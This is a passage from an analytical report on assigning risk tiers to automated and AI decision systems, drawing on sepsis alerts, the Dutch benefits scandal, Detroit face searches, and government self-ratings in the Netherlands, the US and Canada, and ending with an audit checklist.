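Even the better version misses many patients. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each threshold so that the model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases it could score. It can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and they left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. The published rates for the University of Michigan, where this exclusion affected the most patients, give the following estimates for four months.

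| Sepsis cases at Michigan | Approximate number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alert before onset | 810 | 42% |
| Score below the threshold | 540 | 28% |
| No reliable score before onset | 580 | 30% |

A clinician who waits for an alert cannot tell a low score from a missing one. Missing scores may do less harm, because patients without a score have just arrived and somebody is probably examining them anyway.

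A hospital could lower the threshold to catch more cases, but it would also get more false alarms. At Michigan, about 5,300 patients without sepsis passed the threshold, and only 13% of patients with an alert had sepsis. Across the four systems, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. Clinicians who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the true ones.

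The appropriate threshold also varies by hospital. The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan copied Emory's setting, the software would miss many more patients, even though its action rights would be the same.

Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's effect on deaths, so these figures don't show how many patients died because an alert didn't come. Many clinicians would have recognised sepsis without one. The study also counted a case only if the patient eventually had a laboratory culture and antibiotics, so the data exclude the most serious kind of error, in which both the model and the staff missed the sepsis completely.

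A missed sepsis alert does little harm if nurses still screen every patient as they did before the model was installed. If the ward stopped routine screening when it installed the model, a patient with a low score may get no check until they are visibly ill. An assessor can find out whether routine screening continues by asking the nurses, but not by reading the permissions file.

### Selection, anchoring and omission

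The Dutch model affected parents mainly by selecting whom to scrutinise. This kind of selection can harm people even if every later check is accurate. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 parents, 200 of whom have a small error in their claims. Staff check 200 claims at random from the first group and 100 from the second, and find about 40 errors in the first and 20 in the second. If the rules allow staff to stop the benefit for any error, about twice as many families in the first group lose it, although both groups made the same number of mistakes.

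The records then seem to justify the selection. If the agency trains its next model on these results and treats unchecked claims as correct, the model will predict twice as many errors for the first group. *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (NL Times, 2022) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found a real difference of about this size, with parents of foreign descent up to twice as likely to face checks on their childcare benefit. That figure covers manual selection as well as selection by the model.

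One check can also lead to others. In the Dutch files, officers assigned special handling to 233 of the 600 parents the model had picked and to 186 of the 600 in the comparison group. Every later claim or change from a parent with that status went straight to a manual check.

Selection makes success rates hard to interpret. Cutting or stopping 60 to 70% of the selected benefits is weak evidence that the model found the right claims, unless the agency knows what share of randomly chosen claims its officers would have cut under the same strict rules.

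Anchoring happens when a reviewer starts from the tool's answer and interprets everything else in light of it, as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment seem to have done. In the Detroit lineups, the tool's answer also shaped the evidence that was supposed to test it.

Suppose a thief isn't in a police database of a million photographs, but ten people in it look enough like him to fool a witness. A face search is likely to return one of the ten. Police then show the witness that person's photograph among five others that were chosen without the software. If the witness picks the lookalike, police seem to have two pieces of evidence, but the search result and the identification both rest on the same resemblance. Even a careful witness would make this mistake. The resemblance would be much stronger evidence if police had found the suspect through a bank card, because bank records don't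 select people for looking like the thief.

When a tool misses a case, as the sepsis model did, reviewers have no output to check. A tool that only raises alerts needs a separate measure of missed cases, because even a perfect record of handling alerts would not include them.

| Mechanism | What a reviewer can correct | What the reviewer can't see | How an assessor can look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
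| Selection | The result of a check | Whether the right people are facing checks | Check some unselected people at random, by the same rules |
| Anchoring | An output that independent evidence contradicts | Evidence that the output has shaped | Count the cases with evidence that doesn't depend on the output |
| Omission | Nothing, unless something else raises the alarm | The case itself | Look back at people who came to harm without an alert |

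### Whether the fault lies with the people

In each of these cases a person could have prevented harm. Dutch officers stopped the benefits, a detective applied for the warrant, and clinicians are responsible for patients whether or not an alert appears. The foreword to *Blind voor mens en recht* traces everything in the benefits scandal to what individuals chose, did or failed to do. Someone might therefore argue that the tools belong in a low tier because they only supplied information, and that the organisation should deal with its staff.

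The Dutch evidence supports part of this argument. Parents whom staff selected in another way seem to have fared about as badly, which suggests that the rules and the officers caused the harshness. A more accurate model might even have made things worse. If every claim it selected had contained a real but small error, officers could have stopped the benefit in every case. Testing the model's accuracy would not have revealed this danger, which came from the penalty.

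The argument is weaker for Williams. The detective may well have been at fault, but the accounts of the case contain no sign that police would have looked at Williams without the search. The software produced a wrong match, and police mistakes then led to his arrest.

A tool can belong in a high tier even when people are to blame for an error, because expected harm includes the mistakes people are likely to make. If a hospital knows that nurses often misread the display on a drug pump, it has a reason to test the pump more thoroughly, even if each misreading is the nurse's fault. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly about SCHUFA's credit scores when it asked how strongly lenders relied on them.

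Even if an organisation accepts the argument and decides that the people are the whole problem, it still has to find out what they do with the output and what the rules let them do to someone. That means rating autonomy and consequence, so the argument gives no reason to tier by action rights.

The organisation could still give the tool a low tier and control its use another way, such as through a police policy on evidence. This can work if the policy exists and somebody enforces it. When Williams was arrested, Detroit officers had only general policies on technology and arrests, according to a police statement quoted by Michigan Public. The department wrote specific rules, with three independent sign-offs, after the arrest. A low tier for the face search would not have given anyone a reason to write them earlier.

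The argument also implies that a tool's tier depends on how people use it as well as on the software itself. The table applies the adapted US military matrix to each tool under different working practices, and assumes that every listed safeguard works. A wrongful arrest counts as critical because it can lead to prison, and a missed case of sepsis counts as catastrophic because the patient may die.

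| Tool and working practice | Tier by rights alone | Severity | Control category | Criticality index (1 is strictest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch model, strict rules and payment on hold | Lowest | Critical | 1 | 1 |
| Dutch model, proportionate penalties and payment continues | Lowest | Marginal | 1 | 3 |
| Face search, followed only by a lineup | Lowest | Critical | 1 | 1 |
| Face search, with independent evidence before any lineup | Lowest | Critical | 3 | 3 |
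| Sepsis model, on a ward that waits for alerts | Lowest | Catastrophic | 1 | 1 |
| Sepsis model, on a ward that screens every patient | Lowest | Catastrophic | 3 | 2 |

The second Dutch rating is lower because a mistaken check would do less damage, not because the model would choose any better. Discrimination by the model would still be unacceptable. The matrix rates the harm to each person but doesn't measure whether the burden falls unfairly on one group, so an assessor has to test for that separately.

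The lower ratings for the face search and the sepsis model need evidence that people follow the safer practice. Detroit's audit covers warrants going back to 2017, before the new directive, so it can show how often police relied on a match alone in the past. To justify the face search's lower rating, the department would need a similar audit of arrests made under the new rules.

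## Checking a tier: overrating, disagreement and change

Most of the systems discussed so far risk ending up in too low a tier. The spam sorter has the opposite problem, since Huang's formula gives it the maximum score even though it can do little harm. An audit of assigned tiers should look for both kinds of error.

### The cost of rating the spam sorter too high

Extra controls on a protective system can cause harm as well as cost money. Suppose an organisation puts the sorter in its top tier, where security staff must approve every software change, and approval takes two weeks. When a new kind of scam email appears, it will keep reaching everyone's inbox while the update to block it waits for approval.

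The top tier might also require a person to approve each action. The sorter's owner would then get dozens of requests a day, nearly all for correct moves. Anthropic's paid testers let more dangerous commands through as their sessions went on, so the owner would probably soon approve every move without looking. Thousands of recorded approvals would then give the organisation hardly any more protection.

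Rating systems too high also uses up reviewers' time. If a top-tier review takes 60 hours, reviewing ten systems like the spam sorter takes 600. The fuller check on the benefits scorer takes about 570 more hours a year than the three-minute check, and it spares at least 400 more honest claimants an investigation. If the same staff could do either job, their time would be better spent on the benefits scorer.

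Complying with a legal tier can cost far more. appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* cites a 2021 estimate that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to make one product comply with the EU's AI Act. The estimate predates the final law, so the real cost may differ.

To find over-tiered systems, an auditor can ask what each control has changed. If two years of approvals never led to a change and the worst realistic harm is negligible, the tier is probably too high. The auditor needs both facts, because reviewers who never change anything may not be reading the requests.

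### When a write stops being harmless

The spam sorter's low rating depends on it handling one person's ordinary mail. Suppose the benefits agency installs the same software on the inbox where claimants send their documents. The inbox gets 1,000 genuine messages a day, and the sorter wrongly moves one in a thousand. Over 250 working days, the sorter would hide about 250 messages. In a personal mailbox with 40 genuine messages a day, the same error rate would hide about ten over the same period.

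The hidden messages also matter more. If a claimant's bank statements go to the junk folder, the officer sees no reply and may stop the benefit. Officers in the Dutch cases usually sent no reminder, and without one the claimant might not find out in time. After 30 days, nobody can restore the message.

The severity is now critical, because the claimant could lose their home. In the adapted military matrix, the sorter's index changes from 4 to 1, the strictest, although its rights are the same. A clerk who checked the junk folder every morning could remove most of the risk. The agency could justify a less strict index once it had tested whether the clerk finds the misplaced messages.

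### Whether assessors agree

A tier is unreliable if it depends on who fills in the form. Most published studies of tiering don't measure this directly, but they show where assessors have trouble.

In March 2023, appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* classified 106 business systems under draft versions of the EU AI Act. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and left the other 40% unclear, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases included uses in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. These figures are now out of date. appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* notes that the analysis did not consider the exemptions in Article 6(3), and that missing details about some systems contributed to the unclear ratings.

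The institute's newer study applies the Act as passed to 628 German startups. Five AI models voted on a tier for each product, and two people checked every result. They couldn't classify 69 startups (11%), because public descriptions left out details or because the tier depended on how customers used the product. The drop from 40% doesn't prove that the law became clearer, since the samples and methods differed.

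Among the other 559 startups, the software's rating matched the final one 89.6% of the time. Most of its errors were ratings that were too high, including 49 of 270 low-risk startups that it rated high-risk. It missed none of the 142 startups that ended up in the high-risk group. But the reviewers started from the software's rating, so anchoring could have led them to overlook some misses. The appliedAI Institute doesn't report how often the two reviewers disagreed with each other.

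Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, watched eleven practitioners at a large company use an online questionnaire to classify their own systems under the Act. Half of those who answered a later survey had felt confident. Several had gone wrong on the question about banned practices because they considered how someone might misuse the system instead of its intended use. Another 67 people used the questionnaire alone, and 21 of them reported difficulty with particular questions, most often the one about whether another EU law required an outside assessment of the product. Confidence doesn't show that a classification was correct, and the researchers didn't measure whether two people gave the same system the same tier.

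Direct measurements of agreement come from related tasks. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 instances of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 18 and were within one point on 29. They disagreed mostly where a document described a control but nothing showed that the software enforced it. The same problem can arise with the benefits scorer when its paperwork says that an officer reviews every claim but nothing shows that the software requires the review. The researchers gave the control the lower score in such cases, so it got no credit for a description alone.

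A one-point difference is small on that scale, but in a tier scheme one level can determine who has to approve the system.

Agreement was better in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment system for AI agents. Eight people rated threats by filling in 21 fields, and the researchers calculated the severity band from their answers. The calculated band matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 ratings. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98, so the true agreement could be much weaker.

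In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental health experts rated AI answers, and their agreement on severity was about what chance would produce (alpha was almost exactly 0). They disagreed most about the highest-stakes answers. The paper attributes the disagreement to the experts' different clinical principles, so a clearer rating form probably wouldn't have resolved it.

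An organisation should therefore have two people rate action rights, autonomy and consequence separately before they compare tiers. If they disagree about autonomy, they can check how often staff reject the output. If they disagree about whether a month without income is critical or marginal, more evidence may not help, and someone with authority has to set one rule that applies to every system. Agreement doesn't prove that a tier is correct, because two assessors who read only the permissions file would both wrongly conclude that the benefits scorer is harmless.

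### When owners rate their own systems

The people who know a system best usually also have to pay for its controls, so they have a reason to rate its risk low. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) examined 433 AI systems at 70 government organisations and concluded that the organisations had this incentive. They said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems, yet they classed most of their systems as "minimal risk".

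Many of those ratings may be right, since about two-thirds of the systems mainly improve internal processes. But some were guesses. Van Noordt (2024), in slides on the audit, quotes an organisation that had labelled its simple systems "minimal" and expected to change some ratings "when we get round to the actual classification". DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that Ewout Irrgang of the audit office told a broadcaster there was "a drive not to classify AI systems as risky".

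American federal agencies also decide for themselves which of their systems are "high-impact" under memo M-25-21, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies listed about 3,600 uses of AI and rated 12% of them high-impact. Another 110 uses were of types presumed to be high-impact under the memo, but the agencies decided that they weren't. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the list at the Brookings Institution, said many agencies argued that the system's output wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision.

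Agencies differ widely in how many of their AI uses they rate high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs gave 59% of its uses that rating, while the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave it to two of nearly 450, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. Some of the gap exists because the agencies do different work. But GovExec (2026) reports that Veterans Affairs rated a use called "Summarization of Clinical Data" high-impact, whereas HHS didn't even presume that a planned tool to give scholarship essays their first score might be high-impact.

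In 2024 HHS listed a tool that would read forms raising concerns about the safety of children released from government care and recommend which ones staff should look at first. The department rated it "safety-impacting". A similar entry in 2025 mentions only extracting data and checking that the forms are complete, and the department decided that this use wasn't high-impact. The lower rating could be right if the tool no longer affects the order in which staff read the forms. To find out, an auditor would need to ask staff how they choose which form to open next. FedScoop says it isn't clear whether HHS misclassified anything.

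Deadlines strengthen the incentive to lower a system's tier. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the safeguards or stop using their high-impact systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the Department of Energy had removed the high-impact label from two Microsoft Copilot tools and the Environmental Protection Agency had removed it from a records system. The timing could suggest avoidance, but an office assistant may have been rated too high in the first place. An auditor can tell a correction from avoidance by asking what had changed about the system or its use, or which earlier answer was wrong.

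A high rating doesn't guarantee that anyone applies the controls. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from OMB's file, lists 445 high-impact systems. Agencies reported that arrangements for pre-launch testing were complete for 45 of them and left the answer blank for 318. Some of those 318 may have been tested, and many weren't yet in use, but the auditor should ask to see the test results.

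Canada's experience suggests that self-ratings can improve. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, found only five published assessments and no disciplinary action against departments. The pandemic and low awareness of the rules may explain the low count. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, reported that there were 22 by August 2024. Officials who oversee the process told her that quality had risen but still varied. IT departments had often done the early assessments, and the officials thought assessments were better when lawyers and subject specialists took part.

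Canadian departments must also get outside experts to check their answers. The Government of Canada tells reviewers to confirm the impact level first and wait for the department to deal with any discrepancies before continuing. It recommends reviewers from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. But Level I systems are exempt, so a department that wrongly scores a system at Level I avoids the check that would probably have found the mistake.

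An organisation can fill this gap by having an outside assessor check a random sample of its lowest-tier systems. If the assessor checks 20 of 200 such systems and finds that two belong in a higher tier, the best estimate is that 20 of the 200 do. The true number could be anywhere from a handful to about sixty, but even a handful would justify a closer look at the rest.

### Events that should reopen a tier

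A tier that was correct when assigned can become wrong if the system later changes. The appliedAI Institute gives the example of software that plans work shifts. It may be low-risk if it uses only expected customer numbers, but could easily become high-risk if it starts to use information about individual employees.

| Event | Example | What to rate again |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or credential | The mailbox assistant's login gains permission to send mail | Rights, and combinations of tools |
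| New use of the same output | The agency suspends payments to everyone in the scorer's top 2% | Autonomy and consequence |
| Less time for review | Officers get five minutes per flagged claim instead of 20 | Autonomy |
| More cases | Officers investigate the top 4%, or 4,000 claimants | Consequence, and whether review still works |
| Model change | A supplier replaces the model that writes the mailbox summaries | Error rate and review test |

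Some of these events leave a record that can trigger a new assessment automatically. Administrators grant credentials through a form, which can require a check of the tier. Managers can set a threshold for cases per reviewer and reassess the tier when the workload exceeds it. Model changes are harder to catch if a supplier makes them remotely, so the contract should require the supplier to give notice of them.

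Staff can start acting on the same output differently without asking anyone to change the software, so a new use may leave no record. The owner has to look for new uses at fixed intervals by sampling recent outputs and asking how staff acted on them.

### The policy search tool with claimants' files

Suppose one officer pastes a claimant's file into the policy search tool, asks whether the claimant qualifies, and gets a clear answer in seconds. Colleagues copy the idea, and six months later 40 officers are each doing this five times a day, which comes to 50,000 claims a year.

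The tool still has only read rights, so a check of its permissions would find nothing new. The query log would show the change, because a question about a rule takes a dozen words and a pasted file has hundreds. In the United States, the agency might not have an entry to reopen for the tool, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) doesn't require agencies to list every use of common commercial products separately unless they determine that a use is high-impact.

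The auditor starts with the data in each session, which now includes private information and text that a claimant may have written. These are two parts of the lethal trifecta. If the answer window also loads images from outside websites, the session has all three. The auditor should also check whether the tool's supplier receives and stores the pasted files.

The auditor next checks autonomy by sampling 100 answers about claimants, and finds that officers opened the cited rule for only 20. When asked about the other 80, most officers say they would have decided differently if the tool had given the opposite answer. Autonomy has gone from low to high, and the output now materially influences decisions.

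If 3% of the 50,000 answers are wrong and officers follow two-thirds of the wrong ones, the agency makes 1,000 wrong decisions a year. Some are payments to people who don't qualify, and others are refusals to people with no other income. Since someone refused could lose their home, the severity is critical. With almost no effective review, the control category is 1, so the criticality index goes from 4 to 1.

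The agency should stop this use while it chooses between two remedies. It could block pasted files and have the tool return only the text of the relevant rules, which would restore the old tier if the agency confirmed from the log that the block worked. Or it could allow the new use and treat the tool as a high-tier system, with accuracy tests on finished cases and a tested review process. Reminding staff that the tool is "for guidance only" would not change the answers or how officers use them.

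### An audit checklist

| Question | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Does the rights list cover everything each login permits and every way data can leave? | Hidden write or send rights |
| What can all the tools in one session do together? | Harmless rights that combine into a harmful one |
| What did staff do with the last 50 outputs, and what happened to the people concerned? | Advice that works as a decision, or a use that has changed |
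| Do reviewers reject planted errors? | Review that exists only on paper |
| Does anyone check cases that the system didn't flag? | Missed cases |
| How many people could one repeated fault affect before anyone noticed? | A small harm that becomes large at scale |
| Which answers were unknown, and how did the assessor score them? | Missing information that lowers the tier |
| Did someone with no stake in the system rate it separately? | An owner's incentive to rate low |
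| If the tier went down, which fact changed or which earlier answer was wrong? | A lower rating chosen to avoid controls |
| Is the worst realistic harm serious enough to justify the controls? | Over-tiering |
| Do test results and review records exist? | A high tier without its controls |
| Have the tools, uses, review time, caseload or model changed since the date on the form? | An out-of-date tier |
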